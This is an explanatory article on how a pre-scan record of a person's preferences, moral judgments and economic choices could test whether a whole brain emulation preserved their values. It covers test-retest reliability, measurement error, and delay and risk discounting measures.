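# Recording a Person's Choices Before a Brain Scan to Test an Emulation's Values

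## What a pre-scan baseline is and who has proposed one

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, faithful enough to think and choose as that person did. A pre-scan baseline is a record of the person's responses to a set of tests, made before the brain scan that supplies the model's data. Researchers could later give the emulation the same tests and see whether its answers matched. A baseline could include anything measurable about a person, from typing speed to memories of school. The part that concerns values would cover what the person prefers, what they judge right and wrong, and how they behave when their choices affect other people's money. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so nobody has run such a comparison.

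### How an emulation would work

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a plan for emulating a brain in a 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. To scan the brain, a laboratory first preserves it, then cuts it into pieces and images them finely enough to show every neuron (nerve cell) and every synapse, the junction through which one neuron signals to another. The experts at the workshop behind the roadmap broadly agreed that this takes a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software then builds a model from the images by tracing each neuron, identifying its type and connections, and estimating how it responds to input. Finally, a computer runs the model, calculating from moment to moment how activity spreads through the network and exchanging signals with a simulated body.

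Sandberg and Bostrom stress that emulating a brain requires little understanding of how it works as a whole. Given a correct inventory of the parts and correct rules for how each part responds to its neighbours, the behaviour should follow even if nobody can explain it. But without that understanding, researchers could not tell whether the person's patience or generosity had been preserved by inspecting the finished model, so they would have to test for it. They should not expect the emulation to repeat the original's behaviour exactly, because brains are noisy and small disturbances can grow. The roadmap's standard is therefore that an emulation should stay within the range of behaviour expected of the original under the same noise.

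*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for models that reproduce the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs. By this definition, a language model trained on someone's diary is only a simulation, and if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up.

### Why the record has to come first

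The scan would probably destroy the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe synapse-level mapping as an inherently destructive process in which technicians chemically fix a dead brain, slice it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick, and image them one by one. Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on destructive scanning because it is the technologically simplest route, and left non-destructive scanning and gradual replacement of the brain to an appendix. Radiation is one obstacle to non-destructive scanning, since X-ray microscopes that can resolve 50 nanometres deliver a higher dose than yeast cells can survive.

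The person and the emulation could therefore never take the same test at the same time. Friends would remember the person, and there might be letters and bank statements, but the only controlled evidence would be whatever someone had recorded before the scan.

The emulation's own opinion would be weak evidence of whether it was faithful. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, a 2025 survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible later revival, one respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, still express enthusiasm about it. But an emulation that had kept the enthusiasm and lost something else would also express it.

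Sandberg and Bostrom expect a scan to miss any information the brain held only as ongoing activity, which would likely cause amnesia for the period just before the scan. An emulation might therefore not remember a baseline session recorded in the final hours.

### Where the animal work stands

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, only for very small animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of September 2025 there were about ten for the worm *C. elegans* and fully proofread ones for the adult fruit fly, and the larval zebrafish's was still being proofread. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human piece was about the same size, and researchers had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Models of the worm reproduce some basic behaviours, and models of the fly predict how its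 circuits respond during feeding and grooming. As of September 2025, no one had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution.

In *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a map of the male's brain and central nervous system by the Janelia research campus, Google and partners. Hobbyists were soon posting videos of the "fly" playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. The maker of the demo that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, admitted that it was overtrained on one track and failed on others. Anyone testing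 a human emulation would face the same problem, since good performance on material its builders had tuned it for would be poor evidence about anything else.

### What the tests would measure

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as $50 today above $60 next month. A value is a more general and lasting standard, such as honesty or security, that shapes many preferences. A moral judgment is a verdict on whether an act is right, wrong or permissible, including acts by other people in invented cases. An economic game is a task with fixed rules in which a participant's choices determine how much money they, and usually other players, receive. In one of the simplest, a player gets some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. Researchers also distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want or would do, from revealed preferences, which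 are inferred from their actual choices.

An emulation could get all of these wrong and still seem sound in other respects. A cognitive error is a fault that impairs memory, attention, calculation or understanding. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) gives the example of reconstruction software that misses synapses. The emulation could then lose or garble old memories, much as a patient with amnesia does.

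A motivational error changes what the emulation wants, or how strongly it wants it, but leaves its abilities intact. If the builders set the model's response to dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and effort, somewhat too low, the emulation might still recognize its children, do the sums its old job required and describe its former ambitions accurately, but no longer find them worth the effort. It would pass a test that checked only memory and reasoning. This example is hypothetical, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still largely omit neuromodulation, the type of chemical signalling that includes dopamine.

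### Levels of success in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom arranged the possible achievements in a ladder.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, 1b | Parts list; complete scan | An inventory of the brain's components; a full three-dimensional image |
| 2 | Brain database | A link from each scanned part to an object in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic brain-like activity, such as a sleeping or waking state |
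| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, with most memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit or person emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

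Individual values first matter at level 5, but an emulation can reach that level without closely matching the original person's values. It only has to resemble that person more than it resembles anyone else. An emulation of a generous woman that kept her memories and skills could turn out rather mean and still be more like her than like any other person.

Level 6a is more demanding. Its limiting case is a "personalized Turing test", in which outsiders who know the person cannot tell whether a response came from the person or from the emulation. After a destructive scan, the person's responses would have to come from existing records, so the test requires some kind of baseline. Sandberg and Bostrom did not pursue this. They considered the level 6 criteria poorly understood and hard to operationalize, and mainly examined levels 1 to 5. Their chapter on validation covers checking data and simulations,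 such as by running reconstruction software on artificial data for which the researchers already know the true wiring.

### Bainbridge's questionnaires

The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge had by then spent years working on the kind of record that a personal test would need. Bainbridge (2006) distinguished two routes for transferring a personality to a computer: a neuro-structural one, which charts the connections between neurons, and a behavioural one, which he followed. He called this work personality capture and relied mainly on questionnaires, on a far larger scale than ordinary surveys.

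Bainbridge listed 13 software modules. In one, *The Year 2100*, a person rates 2,000 predictions about the coming century for how good each would be and how likely it is. Bainbridge selected the predictions from the answers of some 20,000 people to an online survey. Other modules ask about beliefs, foods, experiences and preferences for various actions. Eleven of the modules together contain 22,000 items with two answers each, or 44,000 measurements. At five seconds an answer, they would take about 61 hours. A further module, then under development, was to add 100,000 measurements by asking for 20 emotional reactions to each of 5,000 events, 1,000 of them from the person's own life.

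Much of this bears on values. Bainbridge took the category of "attitudes, beliefs, and goals" from the personality psychologists McCrae and Costa, who meant it to include values, preferences and interests, and he regarded questionnaires as the established way to study them. But questionnaire ratings are stated preferences. They can record that a person approves of giving to strangers, but they don't show how much of $20 the person would actually give to a stranger in the next room. Bainbridge also imagined people coming back every year to record a different aspect of their personality. That would spread out the work, but if no visit repeated earlier questions, the record could not show how much a person's answers to the same question vary from year to year.

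Bainbridge's purpose was also different. He wanted an archive that would help transfer the personality, whereas a baseline is for checking a copy made by the neuro-structural route.

### The Terasem experiment

Martine Rothblatt, the entrepreneur who founded the Terasem movement, proposed comparing a person with a copy. Rothblatt described the Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment in 2012 and planned to run it over several decades. In the experiment, people store digital records of their lives and interactions, and personality software uses the records to converse as each person would. Expert psychologists assess the person from the records and the software by interviewing it, to see whether the two assessments are comparable.

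Rothblatt's approach is limited as a model for testing values. Rothblatt was asking about consciousness, so a change in values would count only if an interviewer happened to notice it. The software also works from the same records that represent the person in the comparison, so agreement may reflect little more than successful retrieval. An emulation built from a brain scan would avoid this circularity as long as its builders had not tuned it on the baseline. Linssen and Koene cite Rothblatt's approach as an example of the statistics-based models that an emulation has to go beyond.

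### Linssen and Koene's test battery

The proposal closest to a pre-scan baseline comes from Linssen and Koene, who work at the Carboncopies Foundation, an organization devoted to brain emulation. Each extra detail in a brain model requires more money and computing power, so builders need a way to tell which details are worth including. Linssen and Koene defined fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the real person's, and proposed measuring it by comparing their score profiles on a fixed set of standardized tests. If the scan is destructive, the person has to take those tests beforehand.

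They say the aim is to match the person, not to get a high score. If the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. Applied to values, this means a miser's emulation should also be a miser.

The tests are mostly cognitive. Linssen and Koene describe tasks for remembering abstract figures after a delay, finding a way through mazes, mentally rotating objects, moving pegs, retelling stories, planning ahead, and naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They also suggest checking personal memories and professional skills. They mention social cognition, the understanding of other minds and prosocial behaviour (acting for the benefit of others) in a single sentence, without naming a test. They name two questionnaires for spiritual experience. Their list has no measure of patience, attitude to risk, fairness or moral judgment, so the emulation with the dopamine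 fault could do well on most of the tests.

They consider even a comprehensive battery a "necessary, but not sufficient" criterion of fidelity. There is no agreement on which tests an emulation needs, which tests overlap, or what score is good enough. They expect the choice to depend partly on which sources of evidence people trust. They also expect that uploading itself could change a person's needs, desires and goals.

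Other recent writing on evaluation has not filled the gap. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, calls for a separate validation metric for each criterion of success. He names cognitive capabilities and a preserved sense of self as two requirements for medical uses. He also raises the ethics of discarding imperfect emulations while selecting a model, so failing a test could have grave consequences for an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field lacks standardized evaluation criteria. Their rating scale has a column for "personality-defining characteristics", but they left the preservation of personality outside the scope of their report.

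### What is in print and what is extrapolation

Published proposals include giving a person and their emulation the same battery of tests, and recording someone's values by questionnaire in enormous detail. Prosocial behaviour has also been suggested in print as something to test, but without a method. The rest of a value baseline is extrapolated from the literature on measuring living people. Economists developed games and paid choices to study patience, risk and fairness, and psychologists developed moral dilemmas and value questionnaires. They wanted to learn about human beings in general or about differences between them, not to decide whether one individual has stayed the same. Using these tools for that purpose requires, to begin with, that a living person who has not changed gets much the same result twice.

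## How repeatable a measure must be to judge one person

People rarely get the same score when they take a test twice, even if nothing lasting about them has changed. They may be tired, misread a question or hardly care which of two options they get. This variation is called within-person noise, and a perfect emulation would show it too. Before researchers can attribute a difference from the baseline to a flaw in the emulation, they need to know how large a difference noise alone would produce. Psychologists most often publish a correlation across a group of people, which does not directly measure the size of that difference.

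### The correlation and the error

Test-retest reliability is the correlation, across people, between two sets of scores on the same measure. Researchers test a group, wait some weeks and test it again. The correlation (r) is close to 1 if the people who scored high the first time score high again, and close to 0 if the second set of scores is unrelated to the first.

Many studies report a relative of this figure, the intraclass correlation or ICC. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, write it in terms of variance, a measure of spread:

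ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

The variance between sessions comes from shifts that the whole group shares, such as everyone getting faster with practice. The error variance comes from some people's scores rising while others' fall. An ICC of 0.67 means lasting differences between people account for about two thirds of the spread in scores. Some versions of the ICC leave out these shared shifts, so two studies can get different values from the same data.

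The standard error of measurement, or SEM, expresses within-person noise in the measure's own units:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of scores across people. About 68% of the time, a person's score will fall within one SEM of what they would average over many repetitions. A comparison of two scores has noise on both sides, which makes the noise in the difference √2 times as large. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a threshold that an unchanged person would cross only 5% of the time:

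smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

Medical researchers use this threshold to judge whether a patient has really improved. For example, *Structural and Psychometric Properties of Neck Pain Questionnaires Through Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* gives both formulas for questionnaires in which patients report their pain.

### A worked example

Suppose a generosity questionnaire has a population average of 100, a standard deviation of 15 and a test-retest reliability of 0.67. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is 15 × √0.33, or about 8.6 points, and one person's score must change by about 24 points before the change exceeds the noise. If a woman scored 110 before the scan and her emulation scored 90, the score would have fallen from roughly the 75th percentile to the 25th, and noise could still explain the drop. With a reliability of 0.25, the SEM rises to 13 points and the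 threshold to 36.

The threshold limits false alarms, but it lets many real faults through. If a fault lowered the emulation's long-run average by 24 points, the measured difference would cross the 24-point threshold only about half the time. A fault would have to lower the average by about 34 points for researchers to catch it four times in five. Because a faulty emulation can easily pass a test that uses a noisy measure, passing is weak evidence that the emulation has no fault.

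### What repeated sessions buy

Averaging several sessions cancels some of the noise. If the noise in each session is independent of the others, averaging *n* sessions divides the SEM by √*n*. For the same questionnaire, the smallest detectable change in points becomes:

| Reliability of one session | One session before, one after | Six before, one after | Six before, six after |
|---|---|---|---|
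| 0.67 | 24 | 18 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 36 | 28 | 15 |

An emulation could in principle take the test a hundred times, but nobody can add baseline sessions after a destructive scan. With a reliability of 0.67 and one baseline session, the threshold could never fall below about 17 points, however often the emulation took the test. Six baseline sessions would lower that minimum to about 7 points.

Keeping the noise in each session independent is difficult. If someone completed six sessions during a miserable week, their low mood would affect all six, and averaging would not remove that effect. If the noise in any two sessions of the same block correlated at 0.3, six sessions before and six after would lower the threshold from 24 points to about 15 instead of 10. Spreading the sessions over months would help, though over a long enough period the person might really change.

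For the same reason, adding sessions helps more than lengthening them. Extra questions or trials average out momentary lapses, but a bad mood may last the whole hour. Suppose half the error variance in the example comes from individual trials and half from the person's state that day. Making each session four times as long would lower the threshold from 24 points to about 19. Spreading that larger number of trials over four ordinary sessions before and four after would lower it to 12.

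Averaging also improves the correlation. Psychologists predict the gain with the Spearman–Brown formula. If one session has reliability *r*, the average of *n* sessions has reliability *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Six sessions with a reliability of 0.25 each have a combined reliability of 0.67. *Test-retest reliability of a smartphone-based approach-avoidance task* reports that averaging repeated measurements raised the ICC from 0.25 for a single measurement to 0.73, in a test of how readily people approach or avoid pictures of emotional faces.

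Repeated sessions also let researchers estimate the noise in the tested person's own scores. The SEM formula gives a typical figure for the group, but some people are more erratic than others. The personal estimate is rough, since with six sessions the 95% confidence interval for the person's true noise runs from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. It would be sensible to combine the personal estimate with the group's.

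### Why well-established tasks can have low reliability

Hedge and colleagues found that many of the most dependable tasks in experimental psychology do not have the highest retest correlations. They gave seven well-known tasks to three groups of undergraduates, of 50, 62 and 42 people, in two 90-minute sessions three weeks apart and at the same time of day. In one, the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour, and the score is how much the mismatch slows them down. In another, the flanker task, people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the symbols beside it. Each person did 240 trials in each condition of these two tasks.

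All the expected effects appeared, but the ICCs were mostly modest:

| Measure | ICC |
|---|---|
| Stroop slowing | 0.60 and 0.66 in two groups |
| Flanker slowing | 0.40 and 0.57 in two groups |
| Responding when told to hold back (go/no-go task) | 0.76 in both groups |
| Speed of stopping a response already under way | 0.36 and 0.49 in two groups |
| Benefit of a cue to where a target will appear | 0.70 |
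| Faster left-hand responses to small numbers and right-hand to large ones | 0.22 |
| Faster recognition of a large letter than of the small letters composing it | 0 |
| Five scales of an impulsivity questionnaire | 0.70 to 0.91 |

The large-letter effect had an ICC of zero even though it was robust and generally similar in size from one session to the next. Hedge and colleagues call this the reliability paradox. An effect is easier to detect when everyone shows it to about the same degree, because differences between people make the average less certain. But those differences are the numerator of the ICC, so the ICC is low when they are small. Over decades, psychologists have kept the tasks that produce strong group effects, and so have tended to keep tasks on which people differ little.

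Subtracting one score from another makes a measure less repeatable. In the first group, response times in the flanker task had ICCs of 0.74 when the surrounding arrows agreed with the target and 0.66 when they conflicted. Researchers want the difference between the two, which had an ICC of only 0.40. Someone who is fast in one condition is usually fast in the other, so subtracting removes most of what distinguishes people but keeps the noise from both conditions.

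To check whether the students had changed over the three weeks, Hedge and colleagues compared halves of the same session. Reliability was similarly low for most of the key measures, so the problem on most of these tasks was trial-to-trial noise combined with small differences between people.

In *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2017) examined 37 tasks and 23 questionnaires that measure self-regulation, the ability to act in the service of long-term goals. They analysed 150 people who took the battery twice, on average 115 days apart (range 60 to 228). The tasks were less reliable than the questionnaires. A companion paper, *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, reports a mean ICC of 0.80 for questionnaires and 0.45 for tasks, with wide variation among the tasks.

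The 0.80 is an ICC for the average of two sessions. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single session would have a reliability of about 0.67, the figure in the worked example. If the task figure is also for a two-session average, which the paper doesn't make clear, a single session of a typical task would have a reliability of only about 0.29.

### How much better models and more trials recover

Some psychologists have replied that the analysis is partly at fault. The usual method reduces each person's trials to one number, such as a difference in mean response time, and then correlates those numbers as if they contained no error. Rouder and Haaf, in *A psychometrics of individual differences in experimental tasks* (2019), asked whether the low correlations between tasks reflect such statistical problems or something real about the mind. They favoured hierarchical models, which estimate each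 person's score and the spread of the group together, and account for how noisy each person's trials are.

Haines, Kvam and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Using Generative Models to Advance Psychological Science*, reanalysed the Stroop and flanker data, and data from other tasks, in this way. They also modelled the whole distribution of a person's response times, since two people with the same average can have very different distributions. For the first Stroop group, the retest correlation rose from 0.50 by the usual method to between 0.76 and 0.81, depending on the assumed shape of the distribution. For the second flanker group, it rose from −0.13 to between 0.64 and 0.74. For choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, the correlation for the discount rate (k), which measures how fast a reward loses value as it is delayed, rose from 0.64 to 0.74.

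These estimates can be very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.76 ran from 0.46 to 1.00. They also depend on choosing a suitable model of behaviour. *Enhancing the Psychometric Properties of the Iowa Gambling Task Using Full Generative Modeling* studied a card game in which players learn which decks pay, and found that reliability improved substantially only when the researchers combined a hierarchical structure with a better model of the individual player. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, which applied a hierarchical model to 24 sets of task data, gives less reason to expect that such studies can estimate the correlation between two tasks precisely.

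Haines and colleagues say that their correlation is akin to one corrected for noise. It estimates how well people's underlying scores agree across sessions after allowing for the noise from a limited number of trials. This supports the idea that people have stable traits, but it does not make one person's hour of testing equally precise. For a measure with a standard deviation of 15, putting the Stroop task's 0.81 into the SEM formula gives a smallest detectable change of 18 points, while the 0.50 that describes the raw scores gives 29.

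Hierarchical models also pull each person's estimate towards the group average, and they pull harder when the data are noisy. This reduces error for most people but misrepresents unusual ones. In a simple model with a reliability of 0.25, someone who scored 30 points above average would get an estimate only 7.5 points above it. If researchers treated the emulation as another member of the same human group, the model would adjust its score in the same way, and a 36-point difference between original and emulation would shrink to 9. Anyone using such a model for a baseline should also compare the unadjusted scores.

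Better tasks and more trials reduce the noise. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes two tasks that push people to process the conflicting information. One is a redesigned flanker task, and the other combines the Stroop task with a similar one. Both gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials, but that number should not be taken as a general rule. Rouder and Haaf had suggested about 100 trials per condition for typical experiments, whereas Schubert, Hagemann and Göttmann (2021), in *Do Individual Effects Reflect Quantitative or Qualitative Differences in Cognition?*, argue from simulations that researchers should work out the number for each design.

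### Choosing measures for a single person

A low correlation does not by itself disqualify a measure from a baseline. In the first flanker group, plain response time on the easy trials had a higher ICC than the slowing score, 0.74 against 0.40, but it was also noisier, with an SEM of 24 milliseconds against 15. The smallest detectable change was therefore about 67 milliseconds for response time and 42 for the slowing score. Whether 42 is good enough depends on how much a fault in the emulation would alter the score, which a retest study of healthy people cannot measure. *Beyond classical metrics* notes that some authors consider the SEM more informative than a reliability coefficient for practical inferences.

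Measures on which people barely differ are weak evidence that an emulation matches a particular person. If nearly everyone rejects an insultingly low offer, an emulation that rejects it could be of anyone, although one that accepts it may well be faulty. Such a measure can help show that the emulation behaves like a human, which is level 4 on Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder. Level 5 requires the emulation to resemble one particular person, so the battery needs measures on which people differ a good deal from one another but each person varies little.

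### Three kinds of stability

A correlation measures rank-order stability, which means how well people keep their places relative to one another. If five people give a stranger $4, $6, $8, $10 and $12 out of $20, and a month later give $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, the correlation is 1, even though each person gave $3 less the second time. The correlation between those five people and their emulations would also be 1 if an emulation error made each emulation give $3 less than the original.

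Mean-level stability means that the group's average stays the same. Checking it would reveal the $3 drop, but would miss a change in which half the group became more generous and the other half became less generous by the same amount. Living people's averages also shift for harmless reasons. In the Stroop data that Haines and colleagues reanalysed, almost every participant in the first group showed less slowing at the second session, possibly because of practice. An emulation that remembered the baseline sessions might improve in the same way. Researchers could estimate the normal shift by retesting living volunteers on a similar schedule, and allow for it before looking for a fault.

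Neither kind of stability guarantees that a person gives the same individual answers each time. Someone might agree to donate to five of ten charities in March and to the other five in June. The total would be five both times, but every answer would have changed. For an emulation, matching the individual answers could matter more than matching the total, since a person who supports refugees but not opera would hardly recognise themselves in a copy with the opposite preferences.

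The percentage of answers that match, the obvious measure, needs a correction for chance. A person who says yes to 90% of questions, and picks which ones at random each time, will match their own earlier answers 82% of the time.

The test also needs a standard of comparison, because people do not always repeat their own answers. The retest ceiling is how well a person's later answers match their earlier ones, and it is the best match that can be expected of an emulation. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation* similarly used retest correlations as a limit on how well any statistical model could be expected to predict the scores. If a man repeats 80% of his answers after a month, an emulation that matches 78% of his earlier answers does about as well as he did. A 97% match should prompt a check on whether its builders tuned it on those answers.

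## Measuring patience and attitudes to risk

Patience and willingness to take risks affect how people save, eat, drive and look after their health. Psychologists have retested both in large numbers of people and found that patience is fairly repeatable. People also describe their own appetite for risk fairly consistently, but their behaviour in gambling tasks varies a lot between sessions, and the results of different methods of measuring risk-taking barely agree.

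### Working out a discount rate

Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 next month. Researchers call this loss of value delay discounting, and usually describe it with a hyperbolic formula:

V = A/(1 + kD)

A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay in days, and V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person now. The discount rate, k, is higher for less patient people. For someone with a k of 0.033, $100 is worth about $50 if it comes in 30 days, $33 in 60 days and $20 in 120 days, so the value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A reward loses half its value after 1/k days (30 days in this example), and this half-life is easier to picture than k.

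People do not know their own k, so researchers infer it from their choices. Suppose a woman can have $50 now or $100 in 30 days. She would be indifferent between them if her k were (100/50 − 1)/30, or 0.033. If she chooses to wait, her k is lower than that. The researcher then raises the immediate offer to $60, which would leave her indifferent if her k were 0.022. If she now takes the money, her k is between 0.022 and 0.033, and further offers can narrow the range.

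The psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues created a questionnaire of 27 fixed choices of this sort, with small, medium and large rewards. It takes about five minutes, according to Science of Behavior Change (2017), a research programme that catalogues such measures. *Delay of Gratification, Delay Discounting and their Associations with Age* gives examples from a version in Swiss francs. One item offers 68 francs today or 69 in 92 days, and only someone with a k below 0.00016 would wait. Another offers 14 francs today or 38 in a week, and only someone with a k above 0.24 would take the 14. People tend to discount large amounts less steeply than small ones, so researchers estimate k separately for each size of reward and then average the three estimates.

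The questionnaire measures k only coarsely. If nine items for each reward size were spaced by a constant ratio between those two extremes, each would test a k about 2.5 times as high as the one before. A perfectly consistent person could then give the same answers with a k of 0.02 as with a k of 0.03.

An adjusting task measures more finely because each offer depends on the previous answer. Escobar, Morales-Chainé and colleagues used one with Mexican students in *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* (2023). A student might first choose between 1,500 pesos now and 3,000 pesos (about $147) in two months. Taking the immediate money lowered the next immediate offer, and waiting raised it. After six choices, the researchers recorded the final immediate amount as the indifference point, the amount now that the student valued as much as 3,000 pesos later.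 They did this for five delays, from two weeks to three years. Researchers can fit k to the five points or measure the area under the line that joins them, which doesn't assume the hyperbolic formula is right.

Researchers can also ask for the indifference point directly. In *Delay discounting rates are temporally stable*, 53 staff and students at an Australian university took part in auctions that established how large an immediate payment would have to be for them to value it as much as a later one. Their discount rates in two sessions, two weeks apart, correlated at 0.75. This method may detect experimental effects more readily than choices do, which would be useful for finding a fault in an emulation.

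### How repeatable patience is

Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability*, pooled 262 measures of how people discount delayed and uncertain rewards, from 39 independent samples in 30 publications. The overall retest correlation was 0.670 (95% confidence interval 0.618 to 0.716). Reliability was highest for delayed rewards, for money, for adults and for retests within a month. The average level of discounting hardly changed between sessions.

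A correlation of 0.67 still leaves a wide margin of error for one person. Because k varies so widely between people, researchers analyse its logarithm. If the natural logarithm of k has a standard deviation of 1.5 across the population, then with one session before the scan and one after, k would have to rise or fall about elevenfold before the change exceeded the noise. If a man's half-life for money was 90 days and his emulation's was nine, noise could still explain that tenfold difference. Six independent sessions before the scan and six after would lower the threshold to a factor of about 2.7.

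Some studies report higher correlations. In *Temporal reliability and stability of delay discounting* (2023), 680 people completed the choice questionnaire roughly every three months for two years. The correlations between pairs of sessions ranged from 0.78 to 0.86 and averaged 0.83. That average would lower the single-session threshold from elevenfold to between five- and sixfold. But *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* reports a correlation of only 0.51 for 97 people who took the questionnaire twice, about six months apart.

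The measure still seems usable after a long gap between tests. Kirby retested people as much as a year apart, and Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, describe the correlations as high. Escobar and colleagues report correlations of 0.57 or more for Kirby's work and another study with three sessions.

Escobar and colleagues also checked rank-order and mean-level stability separately, which they call relative and absolute stability. Their 23 students took the adjusting task three times at two-week intervals. Correlations between sessions ran from 0.52 to 0.59, and the session had a negligible effect on the indifference points. The intraclass correlation was 0.56, but with so few people its 95% interval ran from 0.31 to 0.76, a range from poor to good reliability. The study took place during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic,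 and Escobar and colleagues suspect that the disruption made the students' choices less stable than usual.

A person's k may be repeatable without predicting how they live. In *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, Arfer and Luhmann (2017) tested 181 people online and found that the tests had decent retest reliability, both immediately and after a month, but were poor at predicting behaviour that should depend on patience. An emulation could therefore match the person's k and still handle its savings quite differently.

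### Testing patience in a virtual setting

An emulation would take its tests in a simulated setting, but the person would probably have taken theirs at a desk. If virtual surroundings alone changed people's patience, researchers could mistake that change for a fault in the emulation.

Bruder, Scharer and Peters tested 34 people on three days, usually a few days apart, for *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* (2021). In each session, the volunteers made 96 hypothetical choices between €20 now and a larger sum up to 122 days later. One session took place in an ordinary laboratory. In the other two, the volunteers wore a headset and explored either a virtual café with a buffet or a virtual casino with slot machines, each with eight animated people, before making their choices at a terminal inside the scene.

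The intraclass correlation for the logarithm of k was 0.91 for the average of the three sessions. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single session would have a reliability of about 0.77. For choice noise, the randomness in people's choices, the intraclass correlation of the three-session average was only 0.34.

Bruder and colleagues found no clear shift in k between the settings. The group's typical half-life was about 59 days in the laboratory, 77 in the café and 72 in the casino. But the 95% interval for the comparison between laboratory and café was wide, ranging from k being 1.7 times as high in the café to 2.9 times as high in the laboratory. The study could have missed a moderate effect of virtual surroundings, so it would be prudent to record some baseline sessions in the virtual room where the emulation will later take the test.

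Response times were less dependable. People took longer to respond in virtual reality, where they had to aim a hand-held controller at the option they wanted. When Bruder and colleagues fitted a model to response times as well as choices, the intraclass correlation for k fell to 0.70. An emulation controlling a simulated hand might also be slow for reasons unrelated to patience, so its choices are safer to compare than its response times.

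The experiment leaves out a large part of the emulation's situation, because the volunteers took off their headsets afterwards and went back to lives in which they could spend money.

Researchers should also use the same test format for the person and the emulation, because evidence on whether different formats measure the same thing is mixed. Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, found that people who were more patient in their answers to verbal questions also tended to be more patient in tasks where they experienced the delays. *Experience Matters* describes tasks with experienced delays in which people's choices did not correlate with their k from Kirby's questionnaire. If the person answered written questions about delays of months, a test in which the emulation sits through 30-second waits could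 give a different result even if the emulation were accurate.

### Hunger and other temporary states

Skrynka and Vincent tested 50 people twice, once within two hours of eating and once after a ten-hour fast. All the rewards were hypothetical.

| Reward | Half-life after eating | Half-life after fasting |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 90 days | 40 days |
| Music downloads | 40 days | 12 days |
| Food | 35 days | 3 days |

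Hunger made people less patient even when the reward was music rather than food. But de Ridder, Kroese and colleagues (2014), in *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach*, found that hungry people valued large future rewards more and were no more inclined to take risks.

Other kinds of deprivation have given equally mixed results. In *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, Downey, Haynes and colleagues (2022) calculated effects from 23 studies of humans and other animals. Sleep deprivation made little difference. Researchers concluded that nicotine withdrawal increased discounting in only four of 11 human studies. The effects of opioid deprivation were often large, but participants in those experiments only imagined being deprived. A meta-analysis by Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, found that acute stress did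 not affect how people discounted delayed money. Rasmussen, Camp and Lawyer (2024) note in their review, *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, that experimental manipulations of discounting usually have small effects, below 0.2 standard deviations.

If Skrynka and Vincent's result holds, fasting multiplies k for money by about 2.2, far below the elevenfold threshold for single sessions. But if a man did all six of his baseline sessions before breakfast and his emulation did all of its sessions with a full simulated stomach, the difference in hunger alone would take up most of the 2.7-fold margin. Recording the last meal, the previous night's sleep and any nicotine or medication takes almost no effort, and the builders would then know what bodily state to simulate for the retest.

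### Ways of measuring risk-taking

In a lottery task, people choose between gambles, or between a gamble and a sure sum, such as $50 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. Researchers may vary the sure sum step by step and note where the person switches. The hyperbolic formula works here too if the odds against winning take the place of the delay:

V = A/(1 + bX), where X = (1 − p)/p

Here p is the probability of winning and b measures how steeply the person discounts uncertain rewards. If b is 1, V equals A × p, the gamble's average payout. For someone with a b of 2, a 50% chance of $100 is worth $33. In Escobar and colleagues' study, the intraclass correlation for this kind of discounting was 0.53, about the same as for delay discounting.

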